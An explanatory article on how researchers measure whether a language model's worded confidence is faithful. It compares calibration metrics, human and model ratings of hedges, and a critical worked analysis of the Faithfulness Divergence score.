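# Measuring whether a language model's stated confidence is faithful

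## What counts as faithful confidence

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, convey some degree of confidence through the wording of their answers, even when nobody asks how sure they are. "The film came out in 1994" sounds surer than "I think the film came out in 1994." Linguists call words like "I think" and "probably" hedges. People rely on such cues to decide whether to act on an answer or check it first, so it matters whether the cues are reliable. Researchers who measure this often ask whether a model's expressed confidence is "faithful", but they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

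### One hedged answer, four quantities

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, discuss a response about Barack Obama that includes the sentence "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." Four quantities are relevant to that claim. The percentages given for them here are illustrative.

Perceived confidence is how sure a claim's wording sounds to a reader, given as a probability that the claim is correct. It concerns only the wording, so a reader who knows the claim is false can still report that it sounds 60% sure.

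The reader's own belief is the probability the reader gives the claim. A reader who remembers that Obama was 47 when he took office in January 2009 might give that claim a 97% probability whether or not the model hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person tells an AI system which puzzle piece to place. They then asked separately how confident the system seemed and how likely it was to have picked the right piece.

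Intrinsic confidence is an estimate of the model's own confidence, usually the share of repeated samples that agree with the claim. If the model answers the same question twenty times and nineteen of the answers are compatible with 1961, intrinsic confidence is 95%. This is a proxy, and the result can depend on which proxy is used. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that three estimators gave diverging results on identical text.

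Accuracy is whether the claim is true. For a single answer it is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and here it is 1. Over many answers, accuracy is the percentage that are true.

So the hedge conveys too little confidence in a claim that is true and, for this model, very stable. How serious this fault is depends on which of the other quantities perceived confidence should match.

### The two meanings of "faithful"

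Yona and colleagues compare the confidence expressed by a response's wording with the model's intrinsic confidence. Their score is one minus the gap between the two, averaged over the claims in the response, so a claim worded at 60% confidence scores 0.65 if the samples indicate 95%. Obama's actual year of birth doesn't affect the score. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) named this property faithful calibration, and both *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) use the same definition. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 159 papers on estimating uncertainty in language models and found 146 that test against correctness and 6 that test against this kind of faithfulness.

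Yona and colleagues give two reasons for defining faithfulness without reference to truth. First, a model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones can match its error rate only by hedging every answer equally, which makes the hedges useless. Second, they imagine a model that has learned a falsehood from conspiracy forums and repeats it every time. Hedging that claim heavily would match its low chance of being true but misrepresent the model's internal state. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) add in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that faithfulness is more feasible, because matching words to an internal state requires only information the model already contains, whereas matching them to the world requires knowing which answers are wrong.

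*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead calls expressed confidence faithful when learning the truth causes an audience little surprise. Its score, Faithfulness Divergence (FD), measures how far perceived confidence must shift once the answer is graded and weights the shift by how closely readers agree. When applied to wording, FD uses only the readers' scores and the grade. Neither input measures the model's own uncertainty, although an appendix describes the goal as confidence consistent with the model's "actual uncertainty".

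The conspiracy example shows how the two meanings differ. If the model states its falsehood in words that sound 95% sure, and 95% of its samples agree, the wording is perfectly faithful in the first sense but about as unfaithful as possible in the second. Rewording the answer to sound 30% sure lowers the first score from 1 to 0.35 but also reduces the audience's surprise.

"Audience" needs some care too. Yeh and colleagues use three language models as stand-ins for readers and instruct them to ignore outside knowledge. The surprise therefore belongs to perceived confidence. A real reader who already knew that the claim was false would feel none. (Work on hallucination also uses "faithfulness" for agreement between an answer and a supplied document, which is a separate matter.)

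### Calibration, on ten answers

Both meanings respond to an older standard, calibration. Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy over many answers, so that 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are grouped by confidence, and ECE is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

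Take ten invented answers from a model whose wording varies:

| Perceived confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 5 | 100% | 10 points |
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 7 points |
| 30% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 30 points |

ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 0.13, but this result depends on how the answers are grouped. Merging the bottom two rows lowers ECE to 0.09 without changing any answers. Putting all ten answers in one group lowers it to 0.01, because average confidence is 69% and average accuracy is 70%. Ten answers are far too few for a real evaluation, but grouping can also change the result for large samples. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that papers rarely justify their grouping. They also checked the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude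 Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

A more basic limitation of ECE is that a model can score well without indicating which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers and says it is "70% sure" of each. Seven are right, so its ECE is exactly zero, better than the first model's 0.13, but a reader can't tell which three answers to doubt. A reader with time to check three answers would have to pick them at random and would catch 0.9 errors on average. With the first model, checking the least confident answers first would catch an average of 2.3.

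The flat model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The varied model scores 0.95 and the flat model scores 0.5, which is chance level.

Real systems fall between these extremes. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a model with a 25% error rate, near-perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71, which they consider typical of published results on factual questions. If such a model withholds its least confident answers until the error rate falls to 5%, it also loses 52% of its correct answers. They conclude that evaluators should rely less on calibration and should plot how many correct answers a model loses with each reduction in errors. By contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider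 AUROC less useful in deployment because it depends only on the order of the scores, so inflating every confidence by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Both points are correct, which is a decent reason to report both kinds of measure.

### Scores that reward stating the true probability

Other measures score each answer separately and then average the scores. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. On the ten answers above, the varied model averages 0.091 and the flat model averages 0.21, which reverses their ranking under ECE.

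Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. For an answer given with 90% confidence, log loss is 0.11 nats if the answer is right and 2.30 nats if it is wrong. Information theory uses the same quantity to measure surprise, which is greater for less probable outcomes. Log loss has no upper limit, unlike the Brier score, which cannot exceed 1 for a single answer. A wrong answer at 99% confidence gives a loss of 4.61 nats.

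Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while stating either 50% or 90% gives a worse score of 0.25. A penalty equal to the plain distance between stated probability and outcome would instead reward overstated confidence, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, as the flat model shows. Yeh and colleagues say that FD is also not one and present it as a diagnostic to be read alongside calibration.

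FD also relies on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under the first distribution divided by its probability under the second, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. From a true 70% chance to a stated 90%, the KL divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1), or 0.15 nats. This is the extra log loss a forecaster should expect from saying 90% when the chance is 70%. The order of the distributions matters, since a true chance of 90% and a stated 70% give 0.12 nats.

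### When readers hear different numbers

Readers can disagree about how confident an answer sounds, although so far each answer has had a single perceived confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives the example "I believe the answer is apple", which one person could reasonably score at 30% and another at 70%. Averaging those scores to 50% would hide the disagreement.

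Yeh and colleagues represent both the average and the spread of readers' scores with a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). The sum α + β is the concentration, and for a given mean, a larger concentration makes the curve narrower. Beta(7, 3) has a mean of 70% and a concentration of 10, so the standard deviation of the scores is about 14 points. Beta(1.4, 0.6) has the same mean but a concentration of 2, so the standard deviation is about 26 points.

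The Beta distribution is convenient because updating it takes one addition. A right answer adds 1 to α, and a wrong answer adds 1 to β. For example, a right answer turns Beta(7, 3) into Beta(8, 3) and raises the mean from 70% to 73%, while a wrong answer turns it into Beta(7, 4) and lowers the mean to 64%. The mean of the looser curve moves much further, to 80% after a right answer or 47% after a wrong one.

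That difference makes sense in textbook statistics, where the concentration measures the amount of evidence, so a belief based on the equivalent of ten past observations should move less than one based on two. Yeh and colleagues instead take the concentration from agreement among readers. A hundred people can agree on how sure a sentence sounds without having any evidence about whether it is true, and no individual reader's belief has to change the way the curve does. The update models an audience, and whether it does so well is partly an empirical question.

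### Choosing what to compare

An evaluator has to choose which two quantities to compare before choosing a formula. If readers will mostly take the model's words at face value, as they must when they cannot check the answer, the natural comparison is between perceived confidence and accuracy. ECE, the Brier score, log loss and FD are all measures of this kind, and all need graded answers. A proper scoring rule is safer for ranking systems, because hedging every answer equally can bring ECE to zero.

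Comparing perceived confidence with intrinsic confidence can show whether a model's wording reflects its own state. The comparison needs repeated samples but no answer key, so it works on questions that nobody has graded. However, it gives a perfect score to a falsehood that the model repeats consistently and states firmly.

A model's wording can also track an internal signal that barely predicts accuracy. In the puzzle study, Poelitz and colleagues found that people who saw only the system's default messages accepted 78% of its wrong placements. With precise descriptions and hedges that the researchers had placed on the wrong moves, people accepted 36%. Hedges placed according to the model's own elicited uncertainty could do more harm than good, because that uncertainty barely distinguished wrong moves from right ones (an AUROC of about 0.55). Comparing the model's own confidence with its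 accuracy, before that confidence is put into words, would expose this problem early. Finding out whether people end up better informed requires measuring their own beliefs before and after they read the answer.

Published results do not always make it obvious which meaning of faithfulness they use. Yeh and colleagues report improving faithfulness by up to 66%, measured as a fall in surprisal on graded answers. Liu and colleagues report an improvement of up to 61%, measured as a rise in agreement between a model's wording and its repeated samples. A method could achieve either improvement without the other.

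## Recording how confident an answer sounds to readers

Perceived confidence depends on readers, so measuring it means asking them or finding a substitute that responds as they would. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose readers who resemble the audience for the answers.
2. Tell them to judge only the wording and to ignore whether the claim is true.
3. Have several readers score each answer from 0 to 100.
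4. Fit a distribution to the scores, to record both their average and how closely the readers agree.

The last step would be unnecessary if everyone read "probably" the same way.

### How people read probability words

Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, recalled in a 1964 essay that his office had warned in 1951 of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

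Psychologists have since studied how many groups of people interpret such phrases. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) summarises research by Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and others. Individuals can differ considerably, but the typical interpretations of a large group follow a consistent pattern, with "likely" ranked above "possible", for example.

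The average probability people assign to a word can hide disagreement among them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) takes its human benchmark from Mosteller and Youtz, who combined the results of 20 earlier studies. In that benchmark, "possible" averages about 37%, but people fell into two groups, one reading it as close to 0% and the other as close to 50%. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, so an evaluator can't work out one by subtracting the other from 100%.

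Researchers can also look up how readers interpret common hedges instead of collecting new ratings. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedges to confidence levels using a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, which gives average readings for 35 expressions. This takes little work, but the confidence intervals around those averages show how precisely the studies estimated each average, not how much readers disagree. A word list also doesn't cover a sentence like "I'm fairly sure, though it might have been 1962", where several cues interact.

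Readers' own opinions about a claim can affect their scores too. Belem and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking 94 people about sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today." Participants scored how likely Sonia thought rain was, and they had no way of knowing whether she was right. Each person scored 14 expressions twice, which produced 188 responses per expression.

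The researchers then added trivia statements that people might recognise as true or false, and tested ten language models on both kinds of statement. Seven of the models gave numbers broadly like people's. But the models' numbers depended far more on their own knowledge of the facts than people's did, even though the question was only about the speaker's belief. The same tendency appears in ordinary writing tasks. When Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two findings that scientists considered "probable", it wrote that scientists "conclude" humans are driving climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccination and autism.

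### Human scores for whole answers

Linwei Tao and colleagues collected human scores for complete answers in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, from firm assertion to refusal, and sampled 10,000 of the resulting sentences. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored each sentence on a slider from 0 ("very uncertain") to 100 ("very confident"). The researchers told the workers to ignore factual correctness and gave them four examples. A sentence with "There's no doubt" scored 100, "I believe" scored 60, "It might have been" scored 30 and a refusal scored 0.

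Examples like these make workers more consistent, but they also partly determine the scores, since someone who has just seen "I believe" scored at 60 isn't judging the phrase independently. The slider is a separate problem because its zero means no confidence, whereas a probability of zero means the claim is certainly false. Yeh and colleagues also collect confidence scores from 0 to 100, then divide them by 100 and treat them as probabilities of being correct. This gives a wild guess scored at 0 the same value as a flat denial of the claim.

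The published test set also understates how much people disagree. Tao and colleagues identified workers who consistently gave refusals a score of 0. They used those workers' scores to calculate a mean and standard deviation for each of the five confidence levels, then discarded every score more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 scores, or 26%. If all the workers' scores had followed the same bell curve as the reliable workers' scores, about 68% would have remained. The test set contains the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three scores, and uses the average of those scores as the human answer.

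Some of the discarded scores were surely careless, such as refusals scored at 100. But this filter removes unusual readings along with careless ones, so the remaining scores are bound to agree. It also pulls the human averages toward the confidence level the model wrote the sentence to express.

Even selected annotators disagree about how certain a phrase sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) chose three annotators per language whose ratings had matched the researchers' own in a trial. The annotators rated GPT-4o's phrases as expressing weak, moderate or strong certainty. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.45 for English, 0.37 for Japanese and 0.26 for Mandarin. These values are low for three broad categories, especially among annotators selected this way.

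The language of the answer also matters. In a second experiment, Rathi and colleagues asked bilingual people whether they would rely on an AI system's answer or look it up themselves. The same people were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. This is a good reason not to reuse English scores for answers in other languages, although the experiment measured reliance rather than perceived confidence.

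### Three models in place of people

Hiring people to score every answer is slow and expensive, so Yeh and colleagues use three small open models instead: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Each model scores each answer three times, giving nine scores per answer. The scoring prompt lists phrases from Tao and colleagues' data, with the mean and standard deviation of the human scores for each phrase.

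Yeh and colleagues checked this substitute by comparing its scores with the human averages in Tao and colleagues' test set. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, was 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings.

This is a strong correlation, but the human ratings in the prompt and in the test come from the same project. Yeh and colleagues don't say whether they kept the prompt's phrases out of the test sentences. If the two overlap, the models could have copied some of the human scores from the prompt. Even without overlap, both sets of ratings came from the same pool of workers, who were given the same instructions, so the result may not hold for other readers. It would help to rerun the test without the human ratings in the prompt and try the ensemble on scores from an unrelated group, such as Belem and colleagues' 94 participants.

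Tao and colleagues report keeping training and test sentences separate for their own scorer, a small language model that they trained on human ratings. Its typical error (the square root of the published mean squared error) was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a simple prompt. The trained scorer is also much cheaper to run, but it gives only one number per sentence, so it can't represent disagreement.

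The correlation can also be high when scores are consistently too high, because adding 10 points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. Petridis and colleagues found that 19 models generally assigned higher probabilities to uncertain phrases than people do. The largest deviations for "unlikely" and "improbable" came from Llama 3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which are related to two of the three models in the ensemble.

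The test set also has few sentences from the high-confidence level, only 64 of 1,622. Rathi and colleagues note that models rarely express uncertainty unless asked, so the validation has the least data on the kind of answer that models give most often.

The scorers' own knowledge may also affect their scores, as it did in Belem and colleagues' experiment. All three scoring models are among the five whose answers Yeh and colleagues evaluate. If scorers give higher scores to claims they believe, the wording will seem to track accuracy better than it does. There is little sign of this on two of the three question sets, where perceived confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50). The AUROC was 0.62 on the third, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. That result could come from wording that does track accuracy, from the scorers' knowledge,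 or from both.

### Whether repeated scores can represent disagreement

Yeh and colleagues compared the ensemble's scores with human averages. Their method also uses the spread of the nine scores as a measure of agreement among readers, but they did not test whether people disagree about the same sentences as the models.

When one model scores a sentence three times, its scores can differ because language models choose their output partly at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls this randomness, can spread the scores out even if the sentence and its audience stay the same. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, studied the reverse task by having nine models choose a phrase to describe a set of probabilities, ten times per case. When describing how likely an event was, six of the nine models had average consistency scores above 0.8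 out of 1, and GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time. Higher temperatures made most of the models less consistent.

The prompt can also change the spread of scores. Petridis and colleagues found that when they asked for an explanation along with the number, each model's scores varied less but the models differed more from one another. An evaluator can't learn anything about human readers from either change.

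Counting repeated scores as separate readers can also exaggerate agreement. Suppose the three models give scores of 70, 80 and 90, and each gives the same score three times. With the fitting method described below, the nine scores have a concentration of 20.3, which indicates closer agreement than the concentration of 15 for the three distinct scores.

Differences between the models are more informative, since an ambiguous sentence might well divide both models and people. Tao and colleagues' original 50,000 scores, from before the filtering, include five readings of each sentence. An evaluator could use them to check whether the sentences on which people's scores vary most are also those on which models' scores vary most.

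### Answers with no hedge

Many answers, such as "The film came out in 1994", contain no expression of confidence, so a reader has to decide how much confidence to infer. Yeh and colleagues partly make this decision in advance by specifying in their prompt that an unhedged or short, decisive answer should score toward 100.

There is some evidence that readers treat a plain answer, one without a hedge, as nearly certain. Rathi and colleagues report that people rely on plain answers even more than on answers with emphatic phrases such as "It's definitely". But people can rely on an answer for reasons other than how confident it sounds. In one of Tao and colleagues' published examples, five people scored the confidence of "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina" between 70 and 85, with an average of 78. A sentence beginning "I'm positive that" averaged 90. One plain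 sentence is weak evidence, but it shows that readers don't always treat the absence of a hedge as near certainty.

The three scoring models don't seem to follow the instruction fully either. For answers to ordinary questions, with no request to hedge, their average scores were between 78% and 84% on the three question sets.

The score assigned to plain statements has a large effect on how overconfident a model appears. The five models that Yeh and colleagues tested answered 49% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly on average. If every answer were a plain statement scored at 78%, average confidence would exceed accuracy by 29 points. A score of 95% would widen the gap to 46 points for the same answers. Evaluators could avoid much of this problem by having people score a sample of plain answers without telling them what a plain answer should score.

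### Fitting a curve to nine scores

The final step is to turn the scores into a Beta distribution. Yeh and colleagues use the method of moments, which selects the curve with the same mean and variance as the scores. If the mean is *m* and the variance is *v*, then:

concentration = *m*(1 − *m*)/*v* − 1

Multiplying the concentration by *m* gives α, and multiplying it by 1 − *m* gives β.

Suppose the nine scores, after division by 100, are 0.65, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90. Their mean is 0.80. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.06, and dividing by 8, one less than the number of scores, gives a variance of 0.0075. The concentration is therefore 0.80 × 0.20/0.0075 − 1, or about 20.3. The fitted curve is Beta(16.3, 4.1), with a standard deviation of about 9 points.

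The formula fails when all nine scores are identical, because the variance is then zero. In that case, Yeh and colleagues set the concentration to 9, the number of scores. They do the same when the variance is so large that the formula would give zero or a negative number. If every score is 0 or every score is 100, one of the Beta parameters would be zero, so they replace it with one millionth.

These fallback rules can produce strange results, as the following calculations with invented scores show:

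| Nine scores | Mean | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| 65, 70, 75, 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90 | 80% | 20.3 |
| All 80 | 80% | 9, by the fallback rule |
| Eight at 80 and one at 81 | 80.1% | About 14,300 |
| Five at 100 and four at 0 | 55.6% | 9, by the fallback rule |

Nine identical scores have a concentration of 9, which is lower than that of nine scores spread from 65 to 90, even though the identical scores agree perfectly. Changing one of the identical scores by a single point raises the concentration to about 14,300. Identical scores of 80 also have the same concentration as an almost even split between 0 and 100. The scoring prompt could encourage such splits when a model declines to answer, because it directs scores toward 0 for abstentions but toward 100 for firmly worded statements that there isn't enough information.

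A Beta curve also fits some kinds of disagreement poorly. It can have a single peak between 0% and 100%, or peaks at both ends, but it can't have one peak near 0% and another near 50%, so it would miss the split that Mosteller and Youtz found for "possible". Plotting the raw scores alongside the fitted curve would reveal the problem.

Even when the formula works normally, nine scores are too few to estimate concentration well. Removing the score of 65 from the example raises the concentration from 20.3 to 28.9, although the mean rises by only 2 points. If the nine scores were independent and roughly followed a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the concentration would run from about 5 to 46. FD is uncertain too, because its formula multiplies by the concentration. Narrowing the interval to within about 20% of the estimate would take roughly 200 independent scores per answer.

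## Calculating surprise once the answer is graded

The nine example scores gave an answer a perceived confidence of 80% and a concentration of 20.3. If an evaluator then marks that answer wrong, how surprising this is depends on the definition of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 proposed definitions. FD multiplies one of them, Bayesian surprise, by a weight.

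### Improbable outcomes and changed beliefs

The simplest definition, Shannon surprise, measures how improbable an outcome was and equals log loss. At a perceived confidence of 80%, it is 0.22 nats for a right answer and 1.61 nats for a wrong one. Shannon surprise depends only on the mean of the readers' curve, so it doesn't reflect how closely readers agree.

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi developed Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an outcome changes a belief. It is the KL divergence between the beliefs before and after the outcome. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells their example of static on a television screen. Each frame is a pattern the viewer has almost certainly never seen, so its Shannon surprise is enormous. But once the viewer has realised the screen is showing static, another frame changes no beliefs.

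*Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* separates the two quantities more neatly. On each trial, people saw a shape and heard a tone, each either "good" or "bad". Only the shapes or only the tones were relevant at any time, and people had to work out which. The relevant cue predicted a win if it was good and a loss if it was bad, with 90% reliability.

As an illustration, suppose someone is 80% sure that the shapes are relevant. If both cues are good and the person loses money, the loss had a 10% chance whichever cue was relevant. Its Shannon surprise is 2.30 nats, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because it gives no reason to change the belief about shapes. If the shape is good and the tone is bad, a loss had a 26% chance. Its Shannon surprise is only 1.35 nats, but it should lower the person's confidence in the shapes from 80% to 31%, a Bayesian surprise (KL divergence) of 0.57 nats.

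There is some evidence that Bayesian surprise matters psychologically. According to *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, Itti and Baldi found that improbable parts of a scene attract people's attention, but the parts that most change their beliefs attract it more strongly. This finding is about where people look, and they might react differently when they learn that an answer was wrong.

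### An earlier way to count commitment

*Balancing New Against Old Information* (Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner, 2016) argues that an outcome can be improbable without being unexpected, because it can only violate an expectation that someone is committed to. In its example, colleagues are waiting to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One colleague gives the first candidate a 75% chance and the second 25%. Another has no opinion and gives each candidate 25%. If the second candidate wins, both colleagues have the same Shannon surprise, because both gave that candidate a 25% chance. Intuitively, though, the colleague who favored the first candidate should be more surprised.

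Their measure, confidence-corrected surprise, is the KL divergence from a person's belief before the outcome to the belief someone with no prior opinion would hold after seeing it. In the example, it is 0.82 nats higher for the committed colleague.

If the situation that people are learning about stays the same, the measure can also be written as a sum:

confidence-corrected surprise = Shannon surprise + Bayesian surprise + commitment − a constant

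Commitment is the negative entropy of the belief. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so a belief concentrated on a few possibilities has high commitment. The constant depends on the outcome but not on the person's belief.

Yeh and colleagues share the intuition that a firmly held mistake should be more surprising than a loosely held one, but they formalize it differently, by multiplying Bayesian surprise by the concentration of the readers' curve.

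### Deriving Faithfulness Divergence

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Start with the curve fitted to the readers' scores, Beta(α, β), and call its mean *m*.
2. Update the curve by adding 1 to α for a right answer or to β for a wrong one.
3. Calculate the KL divergence from the updated curve to the original one.
4. Multiply the result by the concentration, α + β.

The third step has an exact solution. By Bayes' rule, a right answer multiplies the height of the curve at each probability *p* by *p*/*m*. The KL divergence is therefore the average of ln(*p*/*m*) over the updated curve. The average of ln *p* over a Beta distribution is a difference between two values of the digamma function, written ψ, which statistical software provides and which is close to the natural logarithm for large inputs. For a right answer, this gives:

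KL = −ln *m* + ψ(α + 1) − ψ(α + β + 1)

A wrong answer swaps the roles of the two parameters:

KL = −ln(1 − *m*) + ψ(β + 1) − ψ(α + β + 1)

In both cases, FD = (α + β) × KL.

For the example answer, the parameters before rounding to one decimal place are α = 16.27 and β = 4.07. If the answer is wrong, the KL divergence is 1.6094 + 1.5208 − 3.0367, or about 0.0935 nats. Multiplying by 20.33 gives an FD of 1.90. If the answer is right, the KL divergence is 0.006 nats and FD is 0.12.

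The first term in each formula is the Shannon surprise. Together, the two digamma terms reduce the total, because one grade moves the curve only part of the way toward the outcome. In the example, a wrong answer lowers the mean from 80% to 76%.

### What the weight changes

Without the weight, agreement among readers would make a wrong answer look less surprising. Consider a second answer with the same perceived confidence of 80% but a concentration of only 2. A wrong grade moves the mean of this looser curve to 53%, so the KL divergence is much larger. Yeh and colleagues reject unweighted KL for this reason. They interpret the concentration as the number of observations behind a belief, and argue that the same KL divergence represents a larger total adjustment when there are more observations.

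They also reject the expected Brier score and expected log loss, which apply the usual penalties to every probability on the curve and then average them. The next table compares all four measures for a wrong answer with a perceived confidence of 80%. The values are new calculations from the published formulas. The last row uses the extreme concentration calculated earlier from eight scores of 80 and one of 81.

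| Concentration | Mean after the grade | KL | FD | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 2.98 |
| 20.3 | 76% | 0.09 | 1.90 | 0.65 | 1.71 |
| 14,300 | 80% | 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

Only FD rises as readers agree more. The expected Brier score equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the curve, so disagreement always adds to it. Expected log loss falls even more steeply as agreement rises, because a widely spread curve includes readings near 100%, which are penalized very heavily when the answer is wrong. Both scores average the penalty across readers' interpretations, and it is reasonable for that average to be worse when some readers heard near certainty. Their only failing is that they don't measure what Yeh and colleagues mean by surprise.

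The table also shows that FD levels off, because at high concentrations doubling the concentration roughly halves the KL divergence, and the weight cancels the reduction. For a wrong answer, FD approaches half the odds implied by perceived confidence, *m*/(2(1 − *m*)), which is 2 at 80%. For a right answer, the limit is (1 − *m*)/(2*m*), which is 0.125 at the same confidence. Agreement therefore raises FD slightly even when the answer is right, from 0.10 at a concentration of 2 to 0.12 at 20.3.

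Because of this limit, it matters less that concentration is hard to estimate from nine scores. The 95% confidence interval for the example's concentration ran from about 5 to 46, but FD for a wrong answer rises only from 1.63 to 1.96 over that range. Errors in the mean can matter more. Removing the lowest score, 65, raises FD to 2.17, mostly because the mean rises by 2 points. FD for a wrong answer is especially sensitive to the mean when the mean is near 100%, since the limit is 4.5 at a perceived confidence of 90% and 49.5 at 99%.

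The order of the two curves in the KL divergence is a less obvious choice. Yeh and colleagues put the updated curve first. Modirshanechi and colleagues define Bayesian surprise with the original belief first, and Faraji and colleagues note that researchers have used both orders. If FD put the original curve first and kept the same weight, a wrong answer at 80% would score 2.75 at a concentration of 2 and 2.10 at 20.3, so agreement would lower the score. The property that distinguishes FD from the alternatives therefore depends on the order as well as the weight, and Yeh and colleagues don't discuss the order.

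Modirshanechi and colleagues show that, again for an unchanging situation, expected log loss equals Shannon surprise plus Bayesian surprise when the original belief is put first. In the example these are 1.61 and 0.10, which add up to the 1.71 in the table.

Adding commitment as Faraji and colleagues do doesn't reproduce FD's ranking either. For the two wrong answers, confidence-corrected surprise is 3.22 at a concentration of 2 and 2.09 at 20.3. The looser curve, Beta(1.6, 0.4), has much of its mass near 100%, so its commitment is almost as high as the tighter curve's (0.93 compared with 1.07), and the other terms outweigh the difference. Entropy and concentration can both describe how firm a belief is, but they aren't interchangeable.

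### The four-subset test

Yeh and colleagues tested FD on answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension set. They selected four groups of answers that differed in perceived confidence, agreement and accuracy, then calculated the average of each measure:

| Group | Perceived confidence | Concentration | FD | KL | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
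| Wrong, high confidence, high agreement | 81% | 25.8 | 2.93 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 2.05 |
| Right, low confidence, high agreement | 45% | 6.0 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, high confidence, low agreement | 66% | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 3.83 |
| Right, low confidence, low agreement | 43% | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 1.72 |

They conclude that only FD puts the groups in the expected order, which is the order of the rows. But that order comes from their decision to define surprise as increasing with agreement. No reader said how surprising the grades were, so the test shows that the formula behaves as intended but not that this behaviour matches anyone's surprise.

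The two groups of wrong answers also differ in perceived confidence (81% and 66%), so agreement doesn't explain the whole gap between 2.93 and 0.49. A single wrong answer with a perceived confidence of 66% and a concentration of 1 would have an FD of 0.52. Raising its confidence to 81% would increase FD to 0.94, and then raising its concentration to 25.8 would increase it to 2.07. Each change roughly doubles FD. The more confident group's average of 2.93 is higher still, probably because some of its answers sounded close to certain, where FD rises steeply.

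The agreement labels are also inconsistent. "High agreement" means a concentration of 25.8 in one group and 6.0 in another. In the two low-agreement groups, a typical curve has both parameters below 1, so it peaks at both ends. This means the scoring models contradict one another, with some scores near 0 and others near 100, which is more extreme than readers being slightly unsure how to interpret a hedge. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage can't answer, so the scoring prompt's conflicting instructions about abstentions may have caused some of these splits.

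The middle of the ranking is the most debatable part. FD ranks a right answer that sounded 45% sure as more surprising (0.55) than a wrong answer that sounded 66% sure (0.49). The expected Brier score puts both wrong groups above both right ones, which many people would find at least as natural. The difference in FD is also small, and Yeh and colleagues report neither the number of answers in each group nor a margin of error.

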